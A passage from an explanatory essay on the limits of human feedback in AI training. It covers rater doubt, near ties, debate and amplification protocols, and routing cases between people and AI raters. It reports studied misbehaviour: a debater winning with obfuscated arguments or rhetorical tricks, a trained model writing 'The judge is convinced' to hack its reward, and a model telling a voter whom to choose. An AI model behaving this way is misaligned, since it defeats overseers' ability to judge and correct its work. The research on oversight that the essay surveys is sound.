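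Suppose a tenth of all cases were high-disagreement and these two rates covered everything. Out of 1,000 cases, the 100 high-disagreement ones would contain 9.7 joint failures and the other 900 would contain 6.3, so a tenth of the cases would contain about 61% of the joint failures. A developer who skipped that tenth would measure a failure rate of 0.7% instead of the true 1.6%. The share depends on how common high-disagreement cases are. If they made up 4% of the total, they would contain about 37% of the joint failures, and the overall rate would be about 1.1%, as in the random sample. Their share of failures would still be about nine times their share of cases, but most joint failures would happen where the models largely agree.

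### Faults in the rules

The five models failed together more often than chance would explain. If they failed independently and equally often, each would have to fail in about 29% of cases for at least one to fail in 82.1%, and all five would fail together in only 0.2%. The measured figure was 5.1%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, and between models that are individually accurate.

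Zhang, Sleight and colleagues mostly blame the rules. OpenAI's principles include assuming best intentions but also restrict risky content. If a user asks for information that could serve either research or harm, a model may break the safety rules by answering or the rule about intentions by refusing. In another case, a user asks about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model's answer stressed fairness and another's stressed the market, and the evaluators found that neither took an objective point of view. A human rater applying the same rules would have trouble with such cases too. Leaving the question out would spare the rater but hide a contradiction that the developer could fix.

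A joint failure of this kind isn't necessarily serious, and some may not be failures at all. The evaluators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among three or more judges). Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of 5,000 answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. One answer outlined a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 rated it acceptable because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet flagged the omission. If an answer fails whenever any one evaluator flags it, the rate of joint failure in high-disagreement scenarios rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

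Counting "ambiguous" as a failure also makes the result slightly circular. An unclear rule can lead models to behave differently and evaluators to call their answers ambiguous, so it can raise both measured disagreement and the failure rate without any model doing harm. In a blog post about the study, the researchers add that they can't show that gaps in the rules are the only cause of the models' differences, which may also come from other parts of training. They mainly used Claude models to judge disagreement, and they leave human feedback on the scenarios to future work.

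On the other hand, the dataset may understate how many serious failures occur in hard cases. The models that wrote the scenarios refused many requests to write about dangerous subjects, so the dataset contains few real biological and chemical risks, which are some of the hard cases where a failure would matter most.

### Disagreement between models is not doubt in a rater

Two models can disagree without either being unsure, and a person may find it easy to choose between their answers. In the same study, GPT-4.1 told an undecided voter to vote for Joe Biden and Grok 4 told the same voter to vote for Kamala Harris, although both models are supposed to be politically neutral. A rater who knew this rule could confidently mark both answers as violations.

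The difference may also come from the models' policies on when to answer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave six models 100 requests that involve a conflict of values. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to 60% of them with a clarifying question instead of an answer, and Llama 3.3 70B did so for 42%, while no other model exceeded 5%. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that forcing models to choose can make them look more decisive than they are. When 24 models compared pairs of values and could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they gave one of those two answers between 48% and 100% of the time. So forced answers can differ between models that have no firm preference.

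Models can also agree where people are divided. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so disagreement was low. The evaluators ruled that all five had broken the rules, because under the Model Spec, models should present any point on an opinion spectrum, and the spec includes a similar example about a tobacco company. Raters might well disagree about whether refusing was right.

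The stress test is therefore evidence that one kind of failure is more common in one kind of difficult case than in other cases. This counts against the fourth premise, but the increase from 0.7% to 9.7% does not estimate what happens when human raters become unsure.

### Failures on ordinary requests

Some serious failures happen on easy requests. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for everyday kinds of request that make models break simple principles, such as not being sexist. For each category of request, one model writes realistic examples, the model under test answers them, and a reward model scores how badly the answers violate a principle. The search then moves towards the categories with the worst violations. Questions about future technology, for example, were much more likely to produce a claim that AI will rule humanity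 if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A harmless request for funny academic course names for a women's graduation party produced sexist ones.

Most raters would recognise these answers as bad at once, so the confidence rule would let them judge the cases. But the cases are hard to find by random sampling. If one request in 100,000 falls into a bad category, 3,000 random checks have about a 3% chance of including at least one. This is a reason to search specifically for these failures, whatever the developer decides about near ties.

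Models also broke the rules on ordinary requests in OpenAI's own tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of 596 prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday situations, and the scores are not weighted by importance. Newer models seem to follow the rules better, but these results don't show whether the improvement extends to the conflicts in the stress test.

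### Why mistakes on near ties might cost almost nothing

A defender of the confidence rule can accept that raters make more mistakes on near ties and still argue that those mistakes are unimportant. What matters is

expected loss = chance of choosing the worse output × true reward gap

If the outputs are equally good, the second term is zero and it doesn't matter which one is chosen. The theory of reward learning usually measures success this way. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines regret as the average true reward of the best possible choices minus that of the choices a system makes. By this definition, a reward model's choices between equally good outputs add no regret, however many there are.

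The argument is stronger than it first appears. If a rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, larger gaps make each mistake more expensive but also less likely:

| True reward gap | Chance of choosing the worse output | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

The expected loss from relying on one vote never exceeds 0.28, however large the gap. It is highest for moderately easy comparisons, and mistakes on near ties are among the least harmful.

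Older work on classification contains the same idea. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) weights each wrong prediction by how far the chance of a label is from an even split. The weight is |2 × chance − 1|, which is 0.9 when the chance is 95%, 0.1 when it is 55% and 0 when it is 50%. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to reward models and proves a tighter limit on regret when preferences are clear. If the average squared error of the estimated rewards falls a thousandfold, the limit falls almost a thousandfold when nearly all prompts have a clear winner, but only tenfold when nothing is known about how clear the preferences are.

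A developer can also choose questions by how serious a mistake would be. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) had a robot show its user the two paths for which a wrong choice could have the worst consequences. They tried 3,000 random sets of priorities in a driving task and found that many led to nearly the same path, so the robot doesn't need to tell those priorities apart. The method learnt faster than a competing one in simulations, and its questions were easier to answer because the paths differed more.

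Ordinary preference training can push harder on trivial errors than on serious ones. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example in which a model assigns the correct order a 50% chance for a pair of solutions with a large reward gap and an 8% chance for a pair with a negligible gap. Training pushes harder on the second pair, although correcting it gains almost nothing. The paper proposes weighting each pair by its reward gap. This works if a computer can calculate the value of each solution, but a rater's vote doesn't include the size of the gap.

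### When the vote does not reflect the gap

All of this assumes that the vote reveals the true gap in reward. In Luo and colleagues' model, the chance of each answer depends only on that gap, so an even vote implies that little is at stake. This doesn't follow when raters can't see the difference. Raters split 5–5 on the two loan formulas, so Audibert and Tsybakov's measure would give a mistake no weight, even though one formula produces a repayment that is much too high. Their measure is correct for predicting what raters will say, but it doesn't reflect how much the mistake matters to the borrower.

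Expected loss also no longer has a ceiling. If raters can barely see the difference and choose wrongly 45% of the time, the expected loss is already 1.35 when the true gap is 3, and it rises to 13.5 when the gap is 30.

Value conflicts break the link in a different way, because a vote doesn't record how much each person cares. Suppose a charity wants a message for people who have just learnt that they have a serious illness, and must choose between a light-hearted output A and a plain output B. About 68% of readers slightly prefer A, with a true gap of 1, while the other 32% find it hurtful and prefer B, with a gap of 10. The first group would choose A 73% of the time and the second almost never, so the overall vote is about 50/50. A reward model fitted to that vote would estimate a gap of about zero. But B is better by about 2.5 points on average (0.32 × 10 − 0.68 × 1), so treating the pair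 as a tie and sending A would be a serious mistake.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning combines differing raters by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins. A narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how far this can lower average satisfaction below the best achievable level. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and someone choosing between the best and worst possible outputs picks the best 99.3% of the time. If each user answers only one comparison, any training method can deliver less than 40% of the best achievable average for some populations, even with unlimited users. RLHF can do far worse when it must also keep the system close to its starting version, and for some ways of choosing the pairs, the share it delivers can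 be arbitrarily close to zero.

These are worst cases, and most everyday disagreements are milder. Zhang and colleagues' study traced most rater disagreements to unclear requests or to style. But the majority view can hide a serious objection even when raters aren't evenly split. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive language, and suggests that training on majority labels makes models overconfident on those posts. It extends this to reward models only as a hypothesis. It tested one dataset with three raters per post, so a 2–1 split could also mean that one person misread the post.

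The two kinds of case need different standards of success. The loan formulas have one answer that is right for everyone, but raters split evenly on the dementia advice, with each half preferring its answer by 3 points. Giving everyone the same advice, whichever answer is chosen, therefore scores an average of 1.5 points lower than giving each person the answer they prefer. A system that first asks what the family wants might remove that loss.

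### How large a blind spot can be

When the choice of questions gives some cases no chance of being examined, the possible effect on a safety check is easy to calculate. Suppose raters can confidently judge 80% of a system's outputs, and a developer has them check 3,000 of these at random. They find no serious failure. Assume for now that they would have recognised any failure they saw.

If the true failure rate in the answerable cases were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate there. The checks give no information about the remaining 20%, where every output could in principle be a failure. Over all cases, the bound is therefore

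0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.08%

More checks of the same kind barely lower the overall bound. With ten times as many clean checks, 30,000, the bound for the answerable cases falls to 0.01%, but the overall bound falls by only 0.072 percentage points, to 20.008%.

The 20.08% figure is an upper bound that allows for failure on every hard case, which nobody would expect of a reasonable system. But a developer who wants to report a lower figure has to assume something about the cases nobody checked. Under the fourth premise, the excluded fifth of cases contains no more than a fifth of the failures, so its failure rate is no higher than elsewhere and the overall bound drops to 0.1%. If failures were instead 14 times as common in the excluded cases as elsewhere, roughly the ratio in the stress test, the bound would be about 0.36%. The 3,000 clean checks are equally consistent with both assumptions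 and with many worse ones. Only checks among the excluded cases, even a modest random sample, could narrow the range.

### Which hard cases matter

A developer can safely leave out true ties. The birthday messages, for example, are equally good, and nobody is worse off whichever is chosen. Many disputes over length and formatting also have little at stake, and a written policy or a user setting can settle them.

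The hard cases that matter are the ones where a wrong choice would do serious harm and the vote doesn't show how serious. They include hidden differences, such as the loan formulas, and value conflicts in which some people have much more to lose than others. They also include contradictory rules that leave a model with no acceptable way to respond to a dangerous request. These cases can produce the same even votes as the birthday messages, so a filter based only on raters' doubt removes them along with the harmless ties.

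Even a developer who examined every near tie would miss the failures that raters confidently approve, such as a false answer that reads well. Those lie outside the near ties altogether, because the raters are sure and often agree. Replacing raters with AI models doesn't remove the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims as true or false and studied the false claims that both accepted. The rate of such shared errors is

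p₁ × p₂ + correlation × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. If both rates are 10% and the errors are independent, the models share a mistake on 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 3.7%, so more than a third of each model's mistakes would cause no disagreement. Across 15 models and five datasets, up to 37% of the claims that two models agreed were true were in fact false.

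Gorbett and colleagues could prove that some of these errors existed without knowing the right answers, by also asking the models about the opposite of each claim. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. But a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes this test. Choosing models from different developers made their errors less correlated but barely changed how many errors they shared. A detector trained on examples of shared errors ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but only 64% to 66% on new datasets.

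## Turning hard questions into ones people can answer

A developer can ask people only questions they can answer confidently and still cover hard cases. The developer replaces a hard question, such as whether a long, difficult piece of work is good, with narrower ones that a rater can answer confidently, then works out the verdict from the answers. The research agenda *Cognitive Science*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this as the idea behind scalable oversight methods in general.

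*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that the choice of question should depend on what people judge well. When people answer "Is A or B better?" directly, they tend to rely on quick intuition, and they may lack the knowledge or time to do more. They may do better if they see the relevant argument, or if the question gives probabilities as frequencies ("10 in 1,000" instead of "1%"). Irving and Askell want experiments to find out which kinds of question people answer reliably, so that developers can switch to those. They don't suggest dropping questions that have no reliable version, but they want the trained system to recognize its limits and express uncertainty on them.

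Suppose overseers must decide whether a 200-page safety report is sound. The report concludes that a new AI system is safe to release, and nobody can check all of it alone.

### Splitting the report into checks

In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person combines the answers. "Is the report sound?" might become "Do the tests cover the ways people will use the system?", "Do the figures match the test logs?" and "Did anyone leave out failed runs?" If a sub-question is still too hard, someone splits it again, until each piece takes a few minutes to check. The developer then trains a model to give the combined answers directly. Copies of that model become the assistants for the next round, so that round can handle harder questions.

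Small mistakes add up quickly. If the verdict needs twenty independent checks, each right 95% of the time, the chance that all twenty are right is

0.95²⁰ = 36%

For all twenty to be right 95% of the time, each check would have to be right 99.7% of the time.

Most of these mistakes would be false alarms. If the report is sound, at least one check wrongly fails it 64% of the time. If one of its twenty parts is flawed, the overseer approves the report only when the check on that part misses the flaw and the other nineteen parts pass, which happens about 2% of the time. But overseers who keep rejecting sound reports will start rechecking the parts that failed. Accurate rechecks would remove the false alarms, but a flawed part that had passed would not be rechecked, so the chance of approving the flawed report would rise to about 5%.

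Having several people do each check can help. If three people do each check and the majority decides, all twenty verdicts are right 86% of the time, and with five people this rises to 98%. These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, so a majority vote won't help with a flaw that fools most reviewers.

### Judging one disputed step

Debate, which Irving and Askell describe as a modified version of amplification, needs far fewer human judgements. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

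Alice is the system that defends the safety report, and Bob is the report's critic. Bob objects to the statement that 5,000 test runs produced no dangerous behaviour, because 400 of those runs crashed and the report counts them as passes. Alice answers that the engineers repeated the crashed runs. Bob names one crashed run that he says was never repeated. The overseer checks the log for a repeat of that run, without reading the other 199 pages. If the repeat is there, Alice wins. Her win is evidence for the whole report only if Bob is a strong critic, because a strong critic would have attacked the report's weakest point.

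Irving and Askell tried a simple debate between two people who could both see a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge could see only one pixel from each debater, at the end. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. A debate about theoretical computer science went worse. Even the non-expert who was present throughout picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question, which the honest debater never noticed.

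Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge needs to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or names one wrong step. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks that step against its two inputs. The number of bits the judge must read is at most

log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a calculation with about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits, 20 to find the step and 3 to check it. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge checks that step correctly.

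If a judge is right about 95% of such steps, judging one step carries a 5% chance of error, compared with a 64% chance of at least one mistake in twenty checks. But the 5% applies to a typical step, and the debaters choose which step the judge sees.

### Arguments that hide a single mistake

Bob may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake. AISI cites human experiments from 2020 in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find. An obfuscated argument for the safety report might have a thousand plausible, necessary steps, one of which is wrong.

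*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by restricting the arguments Alice may use. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. She loses if Bob shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on individual sub-claims. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues about that one.

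The table shows how likely a random pick is to find a false sub-claim if Alice's conclusion is wrong:

| Alice's argument | Fewest false sub-claims | Chance of picking one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 parts of the report are sound | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| Most studies support the claim, 50 of 99 | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| Most studies support the claim, 66 of 99 | 17 of 66 | 26% |

In the paper's example, if 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single bad study overturns the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. If two-thirds support it, he has about a one in four chance of finding a bad study without knowing in advance which ones are bad.

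The chances at each level of a debate multiply together. With a one in four chance at each of three levels, one debate catches a false conclusion at least 1 time in 64, and about 190 repeats catch it 95% of the time. If every level has twenty parts that must all be true, the chance falls to 1 in 8,000, and reaching 95% takes about 24,000 repeats. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions can do substantially better.

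A developer can make a safety report easier to check by including more evidence than the conclusion needs, for example by running extra tests. This isn't always possible, because some safety claims hold only if every part is true. For example, a system with nineteen safe behaviours and one catastrophic one is not safe.

### A judge who is wrong on an unknown share of questions

All of this assumes the judge gets the final question right. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute proposed a protocol for a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. It is mainly for questions that people get wrong every time, not for random mistakes.

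Alice again argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule that picks out questions on which the judge supposedly can't be trusted. The rule may cover at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a question it covers, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other.

Bob can defeat a case that needs all twenty of its answers to be right by overruling one of them, but if Alice has a hundred reasons and any sixty are enough, he has to overrule 41. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win only if some argument for the statement would survive errors on any share ε of questions. The judge's mistakes then can't let Alice win with a false statement, because Bob could overrule exactly those answers. But Alice also loses debates about true statements that have only fragile arguments. It is less clear what happens when the debaters' abilities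 are limited.

A related paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), proves that a single AI system with no opponent can convince a checker, for calculations whose result would stay the same if a small share of the answers were wrong.

The main difficulty with Irving's protocol is deciding which questions the error rate ε refers to. Suppose people get 100 out of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, so ε is 1%. Debaters trained to win may steer towards unusual questions, and a debate could end up using only the 100 that people get wrong. A judge who is 99% accurate on ordinary questions would then get every question in the debate wrong.

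The developer could instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters ask, which it can at least observe. But the developer would still be assuming that people get only 1% of those wrong.

Ordinary questions also give Bob too much power over narrow topics. If 0.1% of all questions are about safety reports and Bob may overrule 1% of all answers, he can overrule every answer about those reports, and Alice can never win.

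Bob's rule would also be too long to write down. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, which accepts or rejects each question and then returns to its starting state. Testing the copy on a sample of questions would show whether it rejects too many. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard.

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure ε by experiment, because many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that more resources, such as a team of experts with plenty of time, sometimes give more accurate answers. If such a team agreed with the judge on all of 300 randomly chosen questions, ε would be below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the team was right and the questions came from the right distribution.

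Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He conceded that this wasn't a great option. It shows how much error the developer can guard against while the system still makes progress, but it doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong.

### Debates with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition called consultancy, participants could question a single copy that argued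 for one statement.

| Condition | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly improved on what people believed beforehand, whereas consultancy did not. But with only about 90 judges in the debate condition, their 57.6% accuracy is too close to the 50% expected from guessing to rule out chance. The vote did better, and letting the judges discuss the question with each other after the debate added nothing.

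The experiment also gives some support to the confidence rule. Across the debate and discussion conditions, 61% of judgements after the debate were right. Of those made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right, but these made up only 28% of the total, and about a quarter of them were still wrong.

Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Developers can't assume a format that helps people will also help the AI models that replace them.

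A debater can also win votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked.

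The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so rhetoric chosen at random would probably have less effect. But training would select for similar rhetoric, because it rewards whatever wins. If both debaters learnt the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel out.

Irving and Askell expected that judges above some rough threshold of ability would use the debate to correct their biases, but that debate would amplify the biases of weaker judges. They proposed looking for "superjudges", much as earlier research had found amateurs who forecast world events unusually well.

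There is some evidence that a better format can partly make up for a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training with an AI judge, in which a model that argued alone learnt tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced". When the judge was deliberately weakened, adding a critic helped. Letting the first model reply to the critic helped further, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic but no reply. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

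### When the pieces don't add up

Splitting a question doesn't always remove the hard part. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, one sub-question about a safety report might be how relevant an experiment is to whether the next AI system will scheme, meaning pursue a hidden goal. Experts can disagree about this even when they understand the experiment perfectly. Splitting is still useful if people judge the pieces better than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of safety research.

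Combining the answers is also difficult, because pieces of evidence can fail together. Suppose a report relies on ten tests, each of which would miss a dangerous system 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all ten would miss it about 6 times in a million. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. If there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false and every test is useless as a result, the chance of missing the system is at least 5%. Overseers could answer every question about the individual tests correctly and still be far too confident in the report.

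Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols don't handle this well. Debate, for example, typically breaks a claim into a deductive argument, where the truth of the parts determines whether the whole is true. But a safety report combines probabilities, and the links between them may be unknown. Asking an AI agent to select a few key studies would simplify the combination, but overseers would have to trust its selection.

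Splitting a question into parts can also lose what the original question asked. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split test questions into about nine parts each. People answered the parts on which the model was least confident, and the model combined the answers. On questions that were hard for the model, this method raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for long stories, 18 for a very difficult exam and 10 for facts that required a web search, but lowered it by 42 points for graduate-level science. These figures are rough because there were only 122 test questions across eight datasets.

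On three sets of questions about detecting deception, splitting gave no improvement. In one kind of case, an AI system was giving gardening advice and the rater had to say whether it was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini split this into sub-questions about gardening. People could have answered all of these confidently and correctly without considering whether the system was being deceptive.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

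Developers can also route cases, letting an AI rater decide when its confidence is high and sending the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. The AI rater searched the web and gave 50 verdicts per sentence. Its confidence was the share of those verdicts that matched the most common one.

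| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences |
| --- | --- |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding when its confidence was 62% or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence found by the AI | 91.3% |

People decided only 280 of the sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. Routing helped because people were better than the AI on the cases that were hard for it, even though they were worse overall.

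Unlike the confidence rule, this method uses the AI's confidence, not people's own, to decide what they see. Its blind spot is therefore different: people miss the errors the AI makes confidently. By these figures, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it was confident about, and these unseen errors make up about three-quarters of those that remained in the best version. If the developer also sent people a random 200 of the confident cases, about 15 would contain an AI error, though people might not recognise it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends in its subtitle accepting confident verdicts and escalating unsure ones, but it also warns against letting any automated judge alone make consequential decisions, because of such confident errors.

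Xu and colleagues found much smaller gains across a wider range of tasks. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have raised accuracy to only about 78%. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than random guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that sent people only the uncertain cases would therefore have picked deception cases more or less at random.

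The kind of help people receive also affects their accuracy. Jain and colleagues tried nine versions of an AI assistant on the cases the AI found hard. When people saw only search results and quoted evidence, they were right 79.3% of the time where the AI's own verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% without help. Where the AI was wrong, they did no worse than without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments, similar to a very short debate, made no clear difference in either case.

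Evidence, the best form of help, no longer gave a significant benefit on the hard cases once raters had gained experience. By a later round, individual raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant once and keeps using it may not notice when it starts to lower accuracy.

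### Testing an aid with planted flaws

A developer needs cases with known mistakes to test whether an aid helps people catch them. One way to get such cases is to plant the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team tell an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and that another team try to find them with AI help. The errors that get through would show which kinds reviewers tend to miss and how serious those are.

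Such a test also needs sound work, because an aid can raise the number of flaws people catch simply by making them suspicious of everything. Suppose raters review 200 safety reports, half of them with a planted flaw:

| | Flawed reports caught | Sound reports wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the aid | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| With the aid | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

The aid looks useful in this test. But if only 1% of real reports are flawed, then among 1,000 reports it would help raters catch six of the ten flawed ones instead of four, while raising false alarms from 99 to about 347. This could still be worthwhile if a missed flaw is catastrophic and someone has time to recheck the false alarms.

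Real review is also less stimulating than a test in which half the cases are flawed. AISI notes that human auditors may see work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch rare failures. Occasionally planting flaws in ordinary work would measure auditors' attentiveness better than a separate test.

The people or systems that plant the flaws need to be good at it. Irving and Askell make the same point about debate experiments, where the honest side may win only because randomly chosen debaters have not yet learnt to lie well. Testers can also plant only the flaws they think of, so a high catch rate gives little assurance about kinds of mistakes that nobody has noticed before.

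## Recording doubt instead of avoiding it

Some questions stay hard no matter how a developer breaks them up or what help raters get. The developer can still ask them, provided nobody treats the answers as certain. Raters can say that they can't tell or how strong their preference is, and the developer can record how many raters gave each answer. Each of these methods assumes something about where the doubt comes from.

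### "Tie" and "can't tell"

Christiano and colleagues gave their raters separate "tie" and "can't tell" buttons. They told raters to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if a clip was confusing or hard to evaluate. For a task in which a robot had to keep a pendulum upright, they warned raters to expect many ties, when the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells", when it was off the side of the screen.

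It makes sense to record a tie as a 50/50 preference, which pulls the estimated reward gap towards zero, because a tie is evidence that the true gap is small. "Can't tell" doesn't provide that evidence. A pendulum that has left the screen may or may not be upright, but a 50/50 label would train the reward model to treat the two clips as equally good. Christiano and colleagues were right to leave these pairs out when they fitted the reward model.

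A developer can leave a pair of clips out of training and still keep a record of it. If most of the "can't tell" answers involve an off-screen pendulum, then raters have given almost no preferences about that situation, and the robot may be able to exploit the reward model's poorly informed predictions about it. The instructions partly addressed this by adding a rule that a clip showing a pendulum that hasn't fallen beats one where the pendulum is out of sight.

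Many rating forms don't distinguish a tie from uncertainty. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale whose middle level means that the rater finds the two responses about equal or is unsure which is better. A rater who likes both birthday messages equally and a rater who can't check the loan formulas would both choose it. Adding another button is easy, but raters also have to feel free to use it. Christiano and colleagues asked the people rating Atari games to keep "can't tell" to a minimum unless they were truly confused. On questions with hidden differences, an instruction like that could lead raters to guess instead of recording their doubt.

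### How much a tie reveals

The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, adds ties to the Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes that a rater has a threshold of perception and calls a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than that:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(threshold − true gap))

The chance of preferring B is the same with the sign of the gap reversed, and whatever remains is the chance of a tie. What a tie reveals depends on the rater's threshold:

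| Rater's threshold | Chance of a tie when the true gap is 0 | Chance of a tie when the true gap is 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

A tie from the sharper rater is fairly good evidence that the outputs are equally good, but a tie from the other rater, who might be unable to test a loan formula, is almost no evidence. Bıyık and colleagues used the same model for their "About Equal" option and found in simulations that the option still helped when the algorithm didn't know each user's threshold. But each simulated user's threshold was the same for every question, whereas a real rater may notice every spelling mistake and miss a wrong interest rate.

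In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) built this model and a similar one from 1970 into DPO. In their translation experiments, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs made ordinary DPO perform worse, because it had to treat one translation in each as the winner. With the tied pairs included, the versions that allow for ties performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the starting model.

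Keeping the ties therefore didn't improve the translations, but it helped the models recognise ties. At one setting, the model trained only on clear pairs correctly identified 87% of new clear pairs and 33% of new tied pairs. The Rao-Kupper version, trained on both kinds, identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the tied pairs. For most new ties, the model trained only on clear pairs predicted an almost certain winner. Win rates wouldn't reveal this drawback of the confidence rule, that a model trained only on clear winners may predict clear winners everywhere. However, no person judged these ties, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with raters' own doubts.

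An overall tie can also hide opposite strengths. *EditReward* (2025), which trains a reward model for edited images, takes some tied pairs in which each image is better on different qualities and turns each pair into two training examples with opposite winners. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, two opposite labels have the same effect as one 50/50 label, so the useful information is in the separate ratings of each quality. If raters had scored the loan formulas separately for correctness and clarity, the developer could have seen that the raters' votes depended on clarity.

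### How strong is the preference?

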